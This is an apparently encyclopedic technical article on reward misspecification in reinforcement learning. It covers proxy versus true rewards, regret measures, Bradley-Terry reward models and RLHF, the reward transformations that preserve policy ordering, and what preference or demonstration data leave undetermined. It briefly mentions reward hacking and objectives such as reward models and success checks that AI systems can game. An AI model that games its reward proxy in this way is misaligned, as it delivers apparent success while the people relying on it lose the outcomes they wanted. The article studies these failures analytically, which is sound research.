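# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning theory and the measurement of reward model quality

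## Rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In a game the reward is the score, but most tasks have no score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the examples of answering emails and running a business, where the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the work done. Somebody therefore has to write a reward function or train a model to imitate human judgements, and the result usually differs from what the person who wants the work done intended.

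In the standard setup, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward is a static piece of the environment that the designer cannot change. Theorists take it as given and ask how quickly an agent learns to maximise it. The theory of reward misspecification addresses the concern that the agent may learn to maximise the wrong reward. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what people want, from the proxy reward, which the agent optimises, whether a programmer wrote it or a neural network learned it from data. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners should often think of their reward function as a proxy for the objective rather than its definition.

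The word "misspecification" also has a milder meaning in learning theory. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a paper on choosing actions from context, uses it to mean that the learner's family of functions cannot represent the true reward exactly. This adds an error term to the guarantee, but the learner still receives true rewards as feedback. An agent trained on a wrong proxy receives all its feedback from that proxy, so it has no true rewards to correct the error.

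Theorists assume that a true reward exists. Leike and colleagues argue that it does, because if some behaviour is acceptable, one can define a reward that the agent receives exactly when its history so far is in the acceptable set. That reward depends on the whole history, and nobody knows how to write it down. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist, except as a convenient summary of habits, norms and obligations. The assumption is best read as a modelling choice that lets theorists measure how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong one.

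### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The physics of the room determines the transitions, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

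A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as turning a heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The expected return of policy $\pi$, written $J_R(\pi)$, is the average return over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy is one that makes $J_R$ as large as possible. A reward function therefore ranks all policies by expected return, and this ranking is called its policy ordering.

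Much of the theory becomes easier with a change of viewpoint. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

A policy's expected return is the sum of each entry of its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$ multiplied by the corresponding reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the entries sum to 10, so a thermostat that receives reward 1 when the room is in range and 0 otherwise earns a return of 8 if it keeps the room in range for 80% of its discounted time. As Karwowski and colleagues explain, the possible occupancy measures form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies, and a reward function is a direction in that space. An optimal policy is one whose occupancy measure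 lies as far as possible in that direction.

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment, not on the reward. Replacing the true reward $R$ with a proxy $\hat R$ therefore changes a policy's return by $\sum \eta^\pi(s,a)\,(\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a))$. Errors on state-action pairs the policy never visits don't affect its return, but even a small error adds up on a pair it visits often.

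An error in the proxy matters to the extent that it reduces the true reward the agent gets, and the size of the error can be a poor measure of this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses roughly that measure, averaging the absolute gap between proxy and true reward over the state-action pairs that a policy visits. If we add 5 to every reward in a perfect proxy, the average gap rises from 0 to 5, but every policy keeps its rank and the agent still learns what it should.

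### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the true reward lost by using the policy the proxy favours instead of a better one. There is more than one way to pick the two policies, and the choice matters a good deal.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare optimal policies. They take the best policy under the true reward and the best policy under the proxy, and compute the difference in true return, $J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$. This assumes that training finishes the job. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, consider instead any pair of policies in which the proxy gives $\pi_2$ a return at least as high as $\pi_1$, and ask how much true reward a move from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ could lose:

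$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2 \,:\, J_{\hat R}(\pi_2) \,\ge\, J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)} \; \frac{J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)}.$$

The denominator is the range of achievable true return, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

An example from Gleave and colleagues shows how much the regret between optimal policies can differ from the worst-case regret. An agent can go to one of three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned proxy reward ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. The optimal policy under either reward goes to A, so the regret between optimal policies is zero. A policy that splits its choices evenly between A and B has a true return of 0.75, while one that always goes to C has a true return of 0. Both have a proxy return of 0.5, so replacing the first policy with the second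 does not lower the proxy return. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.75, out of a maximum possible loss of 1.

Worst-case regret is the safer quantity when training may stop early, as it nearly always does with large models, or when training starts from a policy that is already decent. It is also strict, because a pair of policies that no training run would pass through counts as much as a pair that every run passes through. Skalse and colleagues call their definition fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might be useful.

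### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to write down a reward for a good answer to a question, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Leike and colleagues built their proposal on this asymmetry. It separates learning what to achieve, using a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, using a policy.

A reward model is a proxy reward learned from data. For language models it is usually itself a language model, modified so that it reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $\hat R(x,y)$. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

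$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(x,y_1) - \hat R(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring one is 73%. If they score 4 and 1, it is 95%. Training lowers the average penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they picked the other. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% and the same penalties, so comparisons give information only about the differences between scores for the same prompt, not their absolute level.

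*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an example of this procedure. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs.

What follows is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, the optimiser can push the policy a long way from the text on which people gave their judgements. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty:

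$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, meaning the model before this stage of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. In the exact solution, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses in its analysis, each response's new probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$ and then rescaled. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of proxy reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses. At $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake in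 the reward model.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. It draws N responses from a fixed policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering $\beta$ in RLHF.

In both procedures, a single-turn chat model faces a one-step problem. The prompt is the state, the entire response is the action, and the episode ends there. Discounting therefore has no effect, and the occupancy measure reduces to the frequency of each prompt times the probability of each response to it. This makes long-horizon theory much simpler when applied to an ordinary reward model, but not when applied to a system that holds a long conversation or works through a task with tools. RLHF is also only one part of current practice. In the 2026 version of his book, Lambert places it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,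 where an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, replaces the reward model. These checks are also proxies, and AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists sparse success criteria together with reward models among the objectives that AI systems can game.

### How a proxy comes to be wrong

The simplest way to misspecify a reward is to leave out a relevant feature. The thermostat's owner presumably pays for fuel, but a reward of 1 for a warm room ignores that cost. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that omits some relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. For language models the omission may be inherent because, as AISI observes, human values concern things like suffering or biodiversity, while a reward model takes text as its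 input.

A designer can also include every feature but give one the wrong weight, such as by counting fuel at a tenth of its price. The InstructGPT team knowingly did something similar. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when comparing responses for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The team explained that changing the priority in training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left to later work.

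A learned reward can also fail because it was trained on too few comparisons. Its scores are then partly due to chance, and optimisation favours high-scoring responses, including those that scored high by chance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small constructed example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training. More data of the right kind reduces this sort of error.

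More data does not correct a wrong model of the people giving feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula treats every choice as a noisy measurement of one underlying score. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Users had written most of the prompts, so the labellers had to guess what those users meant. If labellers consistently guess wrong, or if two groups of them want different things, a larger dataset reproduces the error more precisely.

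### Why training a policy is a weak test

The obvious way to test a proxy reward is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and note that most earlier work on learned rewards relied on it. The method suits someone who will deploy that same policy in the environment where it was tested, but it has serious weaknesses as a test of the reward function.

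Evaluating a reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. If the policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the reward may be fine and the optimiser may have failed to maximise it. Leike and colleagues favoured a separate reward model partly because it lets engineers tell these cases apart, but that requires some way of examining the reward model on its own.

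Good behaviour in one environment doesn't prove that the learned reward is right either. The agent that learned the ranking A, C, B goes to A, as the user wanted, and passes the test. If the environment then changes so that A is out of reach, the same reward leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least, even though B is available. Its regret in the new environment is the full difference between the best and worst achievable returns. Gleave and colleagues point out that many reward functions produce the right behaviour in any one environment, but only a small subset of them agree with the user's preferences elsewhere.

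Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge the reward function directly. One is to measure its distance from another reward function. Another is to check its predictions on held-out comparisons. This check is only as reliable as the coverage of the test data, meaning how well the data represent what the optimised policy will do.

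## Which differences between reward functions matter

Any direct comparison of two reward functions needs a rule about which differences to ignore, because reward functions with very different values can rank policies identically. In a problem with one state and three actions, where the episode ends after one action, suppose one reward function assigns the actions 3, 2 and 1, and another assigns them 35, 25 and 15. The Euclidean distance between the two is about 42. But each value in the second is ten times its counterpart in the first, plus 5, so a policy with expected return $J$ under the first has expected return $10J + 5$ under the second. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies the same way, including policies that choose at random.

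Multiplying (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) by 0.001 gives two reward functions less than 0.003 apart. For any policy, the two expected returns add up to 0.004, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and the best policy under one reward function is the worst under the other. An engineer who checked only the distance between them would accept this pair and reject the first.

### Three changes that leave the policy ordering alone

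In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) works with rewards that can depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action. Three kinds of change to such a reward preserve the policy ordering.

**Potential shaping.** Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

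$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state enters the return twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

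Designers use shaping to give hints. Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in the middle of the room and 0 everywhere else. Stepping into the middle gives a shaping reward of 9. Stepping out on the next move gives −10, which is worth −9 after discounting. The robot gains nothing overall from shaping, whether it walks through once or paces back and forth. A plain bonus of 9 for each arrival in the middle would have rewarded it for pacing.

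Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −50 in every state adds 5 to each step and 50 to every policy's return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that every step around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward without giving looping any advantage, as happens here because the discounted total is the same for all policies. However, if the agent can influence when or where an episode ends, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ depends on its behaviour, so designers normally set the potential to zero in terminal states. Adding 5 to every step breaks that rule and would give an agent that can end the episode a reason to prolong it.

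For a single-turn chat model, shaping means subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model also determines rewards only up to such an offset. The offset can't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, but it makes scores for different prompts impossible to compare. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that shaping can reverse a preference between two distributions of trajectories if they have different starting states.

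**Positive scaling.** Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. Scaling can still change the trained policy. In RLHF with a KL penalty, a tenfold larger reward has the same effect as a tenfold smaller $\beta$. Two reward models with the same policy ordering will therefore produce different trained policies unless the engineer adjusts the penalty.

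**S'-redistribution.** Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, added a change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. If $\tau(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states after action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

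Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one outcome and 0 for the other has the same average as 5 for both, or as 1,000 for one and −990 for the other, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Transitions with probability zero can have any reward, since they never contribute to the return. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed in this way, because it is the same whichever state follows.

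### The policy-ordering theorem

By Skalse's theorem, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem holds for a fixed transition function and discount factor, with finitely many states and actions and every state reachable.

We have already seen why the three changes are safe. The proof that no other change is safe uses the geometry of occupancy measures, which form a convex set. Expected return is a linear function on this set. If two linear functions rank all the points of a convex set in the same order, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so $J_1 = aJ_2 + b$ with $a > 0$. Scaling accounts for $a$ and shaping for $b$. Any remaining difference leaves every policy's return unchanged, and Skalse shows by counting dimensions that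 redistribution and shaping cover all such differences.

Much of a reward function is irrelevant to how it ranks policies. With three states and two actions, a reward function is a list of 18 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution can vary it in 12 independent directions and shaping in 3 more. The ranking depends only on the remaining 3 dimensions, and scaling them all equally doesn't change it. A distance between reward functions that ignores this will mostly measure differences that don't affect the ranking. The usual remedy is canonicalisation, which converts equivalent rewards to a common form before comparing them.

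A reward function can rank actions correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (10, 2, 1) put the three actions in the same order. A policy that takes the first action 40% of the time and the third action otherwise has an expected return of 1.8 under the first reward and 4.6 under the second. Always taking the second action returns 2 under both, so it is the better policy under the first reward and much the worse one under the second.

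Someone who only cares about optimal policies can tolerate more differences between reward functions. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (3, −50, 2.9) have the same optimal policy but differ widely on the other two actions. In a longer problem, one can keep the same optimal policies by choosing any new set of state values and setting the rewards so that the optimal actions attain those values exactly and all other actions fall short. Skalse proves that every reward with the same optimal policies arises in this way. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves that some bonuses that depend on the agent's history also preserve optimal policies, although no potential function could produce them.

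### What the data cannot settle

A learned reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ of the true reward $R^*$. A learner with unlimited data could end up with any $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. Let $g$ be whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if $f(R') = f(R^*)$ always implies $g(R') = g(R^*)$.

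They worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function. In the table below, "noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the returns of whole trajectories or parts of trajectories. A "noisily rational" expert usually takes the best action and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a similar exponential formula.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined | Does it fix the policy ordering in the same environment? |
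|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the ambiguity of the noisy version, plus positive scaling | Not always |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution | Yes |
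| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Not usually; it fixes the optimal policies |

Noisy judges are more informative than perfect ones because their error rate reveals the size of the gap between rewards. A perfect judge always picks the first action over the second, whether the rewards are (3, 2, 1) or (10, 2, 1). A Bradley-Terry judge picks it 73% of the time with the first set of rewards and 99.97% of the time with the second. The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent then has to weigh a chance of the best result against a chance of the worst, which it can't do from the order of the rewards alone.

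This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that judgements with other kinds of noise may contain no information about the size of the gap. The advantage also depends on having enough repeated judgements to estimate each probability accurately, and telling 99.97% from 99.9% takes thousands. People also don't follow the formula exactly.

Demonstrations by an optimal expert leave the most ambiguity about the reward function. An expert who always takes the first of three actions doesn't show how good the other two are. This ambiguity is harmless if training reaches the optimum and the environment stays the same, because the learner can still copy the expert. It becomes a problem if training stops early or the first action is no longer available.

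### When the environment changes

A reward learned in one environment can fail badly in another that is only slightly different. Suppose an action leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability during training, and its true reward is zero either way. A learned reward of 1,000 for $s_1$ and −1,000 for $s_2$ also averages zero, so data that reveal only expected rewards can't rule it out. If the action leads to $s_1$ 60% of the time in deployment, its expected learned reward is 200, although its true reward is still zero. Swapping the signs of the two learned rewards would make the expected value −200.

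Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for data that are unaffected by S'-redistribution. For any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, at the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces those values and still fits the data perfectly. The result covers demonstrations from all the experts in the table. Skalse also shows that changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was designed for. The robot's hints summed to zero at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 it earns 9 for entering the middle of the room and loses 9.9 for leaving, a net loss of 0.9 per pass.

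These are worst cases, and the first requires extreme rewards that offset each other. If the learner limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, the error in the example could not exceed 0.2 per action. If it correctly assumed that rewards depend only on the state and action, the error would disappear. Data from a second environment can also help, because the average reward can be zero at both 50% and 60% only if both outcomes have zero reward. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Cao and others that reduces the ambiguity of demonstrations in this way.

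Trajectory comparisons are more robust here because the judge sees which outcome occurred. Under the true reward, a judge comparing a trajectory through $s_1$ with one through $s_2$ would choose each half the time, which rules out a gap of 2,000 points. The results in the table imply that a reward learned from ideal comparison data still ranks policies correctly when the probabilities change, provided the discount factor stays the same and no previously unreachable transition becomes possible. The data do not constrain the reward for such a transition.

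### Agreement in every environment

A stricter requirement is that two reward functions rank all policies alike under every transition function. Of the three harmless changes, only S'-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. The other two, potential shaping and positive scaling, always meet the stricter requirement. However, two reward functions can also meet it when they differ in ways that potential shaping and positive scaling cannot account for.

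Skalse's counterexample needs only one action that pays anything. Under $R_1$, taking action $a$ in state $s_0$ pays 1 if it leads to $s_1$ and $\varepsilon$ if it leads to $s_2$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Under $R_2$ the two payments are swapped. Everything else pays zero. If $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and to $s_2$ with probability $q$, then

$$J_1(\pi) = \eta^{\pi}(s_0,a)\,(p + \varepsilon q), \qquad J_2(\pi) = \eta^{\pi}(s_0,a)\,(\varepsilon p + q).$$

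Each return equals the discounted frequency of taking $a$ in $s_0$ times a constant that does not depend on the policy. The two constants are both positive, or both zero if $a$ never leads to either state. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, they are 0.95 and 0.55. Whatever the probabilities, both rewards rank policies by how often they take $a$ in $s_0$.

No combination of shaping and scaling can turn one of these reward functions into the other. A move from a state back to itself has zero reward under both, so the potential must be zero in all three states. That leaves only scaling, and no single multiplier can turn both 1 into $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ into 1.

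Skalse also proves that the natural guess is correct under a stricter condition, that the two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state in the same order, including distributions that no policy could produce. $R_1$ and $R_2$ fail that test, since one ranks the trajectory through $s_1$ higher and the other ranks the trajectory through $s_2$ higher. An agent can't choose between those trajectories, because it controls only whether to take $a$, and the environment determines where $a$ leads. The example also depends on the transition probabilities. If a second action in $s_0$ had a reward of 0.7 under both functions and the episode ended after one move, $R_1$ and $R_2$ would have different optimal actions whenever $a$ was certain to lead to $s_1$.

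The exact condition for two reward functions to agree in every environment is not yet known, nor is the condition for them to share their optimal policies in every environment. Skalse has conjectured that the two conditions coincide, except where the optimal policies don't depend on the transition function. As worded, the conjecture is false. Suppose an agent has two sensible actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and two terrible ones, with rewards of −100 and −200. Which sensible action is better depends on where they lead, but if the discount factor is 0.9, neither terrible action is ever optimal. Swapping the terrible actions' rewards therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, but it reverses the ranking of the policies that always take one or the other.

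The conjecture still fails if we exclude actions that can never be optimal. Suppose one action always gives zero reward, while actions $a$ and $c$ give zero if they lead to $s_1$ and a penalty if they lead to $s_2$. The penalty is 1 for $a$ and 2 for $c$ under one reward function, and the reverse under the other. Because the agent can always get zero, $a$ and $c$ are optimal exactly when they are certain to avoid $s_2$, whatever the size of the penalty. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policies in every environment, and each action is optimal in some environment. But in an environment where $a$ and $c$ both lead to $s_2$, the two functions rank them in opposite orders.

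Neither condition appears to have been found as of December 2026. The closest recent work, *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026), solves the reverse problem of when two transition functions give the same optimal actions for every reward. If rewards depend only on the state and action, many different transition functions can give the same optimal actions. If rewards may also depend on the next state, and at least one state offers a choice of actions, the optimal actions identify almost every transition function that gives all next states a positive probability. Batra describes earlier research on reward invariance as holding the transition model fixed, the restriction that Skalse's questions would remove.

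## When the assumptions behind a learned reward are false

So far the learner has had a correct account of how its data arose, and the only question was how much the data left open. In practice that account is always partly wrong. A reward-learning method never observes a reward. It observes actions or choices and works backwards from them, using an assumed link between what people want and what they do or say. Call the assumed link $f$ and the real one $g$. With unlimited data, the learner sees $g(R^*)$ exactly and settles on a reward $\hat R$ for which

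$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the difference ends up in $\hat R$, however much data there is.

Skalse notes that a complete account of $g$ would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Some error in $f$ is therefore unavoidable, and the important question is whether a small error in $f$ can cause a large error in the reward.

### Three models of behaviour

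Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Its usual models start from $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An optimal agent always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$. A Boltzmann-rational agent, the noisily rational expert of the last section, picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises

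$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable its choice is and $\alpha$ sets the value of that unpredictability.

In a one-step problem with two actions whose rewards differ by 1, an optimal agent always takes the better action, while the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy agents take it 73% of the time if $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are both 1. These two agents differ in longer problems, because the Boltzmann agent values each action as if it will act optimally afterward, while the maximum-entropy agent accounts for its own future randomness.

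### Which errors do the damage

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, characterize which differences between $f$ and $g$ these models can tolerate. They measure the resulting error by STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Under either of the two noisy models, the error stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$ exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of their true reward. An example is a shopper who is Boltzmann-rational but chooses as if they liked sugar slightly more than they do.

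A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this standard. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behavior as doubling every reward, which does not change the policy ordering. A wrong $\alpha$ is harmless for the same reason. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible, and two unrelated rewards are typically about that far apart.

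They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, which is easy to work through with numbers. The edges of the grid wrap round, so every square is like every other. A person who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the person's true rewards are:

| Actual movement | True reward |
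|---|---|
| Straight right | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 2 |
| Straight left | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 |

Trying to go right has an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left averages −1, and up and down average 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ therefore tries right 53% of the time, up and down 20% each, and left 7%.

Now suppose the learner has the right model of behaviour and the right $\beta$, but wrongly assumes that the floor is dry and every step goes where the person aims it. A reward of 1 for right, 0 for up and down, and −1 for left reproduces the person's choices perfectly, so the learner cannot detect the mistake from the data. A robot that optimises this reward on a dry floor walks right forever and gets −1 of true reward per step, the worst any policy can do on that floor, when walking left would give 1.

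The learned reward can fail on the slippery floor too. The learner's model rules out diagonal steps, so the data don't constrain the rewards it assigns to them.

How serious this is depends on the size of the error in the dynamics. If steps went astray only 1% of the time, the person would behave the same way only if the reward were 199 for a diagonal step to the right and −1 for a straight one. As with the changed environments in the last section, the worst cases need extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these cases, provided the set still contains the true reward.

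Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take an action that gives a reward of −92 now and 100 one step later. The action is worth 95 − 92 = 3. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain the choice equally well with a reward of 93 now and −100 one step later, since 93 − 90 is also 3. That reward reverses the timing of gains and losses, and at the person's own discount factor it would make the action worth 93 − 95 = −2. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.05 is plausible.

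Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a good result when the observed policy is slightly off. This is less serious than it sounds, because the guarantee can fail over differences that hardly matter. Someone who is almost indifferent between two actions might choose the better one 50.1% of the time, and a tiny error in that figure can reverse the inferred preference. STARC distance ignores the scale of the reward, so it treats the reversal as total, even though the person would hardly notice getting the worse action.

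Stronger assumptions allow more reassuring bounds. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates hidden states, such as what a user intends, using an imperfect model of the dynamics. The learner then fits a Bradley-Terry reward from a restricted family to comparisons of trajectories. Part of the error in the reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Another part, caused by the imperfect dynamics model, remains but is bounded in terms of that model's error.

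This requires a mixing condition, $(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$. $\kappa_P$ is the least overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the least overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Under this condition, the influence of past states fades quickly enough that errors in the estimated state don't build up. The condition fails whenever some action leads with certainty from two different states to two different next states, which rules out a lot of ordinary software and most board games.

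### Watching someone who is still learning

All three models assume that a person already knows what each action is worth. But a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding that they like thrillers, and a learner that treats every early choice as a preference will misinterpret this exploration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from actions alone when the person is still learning what each action is worth.

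The first assumption is only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward lost by not always taking the best action goes to zero over time. The observer can then recover the best action by an almost trivial method: choosing, at each step, whatever the person did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

Nothing more is guaranteed, because a no-regret learner's actions can reveal as little about the rewards as an optimal expert's. A learner that always takes the first of three actions has no regret if the rewards are (1, 0, 0), and also if they are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any estimate of the rewards must be far from at least one of these, and observing more actions doesn't help.

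The observer can do better if the person converges to Boltzmann-rational behaviour, because the person's mistakes are then informative, as they were with noisy judges. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate the rewards from the logarithm of how often the person has taken each action. If the person's cumulative error grows like the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like one over the square root of time, so a hundred times as many observations cut it about tenfold.

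The bound also contains the inverse of the probability of the rarest action. If the person takes that action 1% of the time, this multiplies the bound by 100, so the guarantee is weakest for the actions people most avoid. The researchers conjecture a bound without this factor on the difference between the predicted and true Boltzmann policies, but they haven't proved it.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

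Most reward models learn from comparisons and assume that the Bradley-Terry formula links rewards to preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the formula is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions. An engineer can meet this condition by generating "good" and "bad" responses separately, but human judgements are not guaranteed to meet it.

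When the formula that converts scores into choice probabilities is wrong, training still converges. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward then depends partly on which comparisons were collected.

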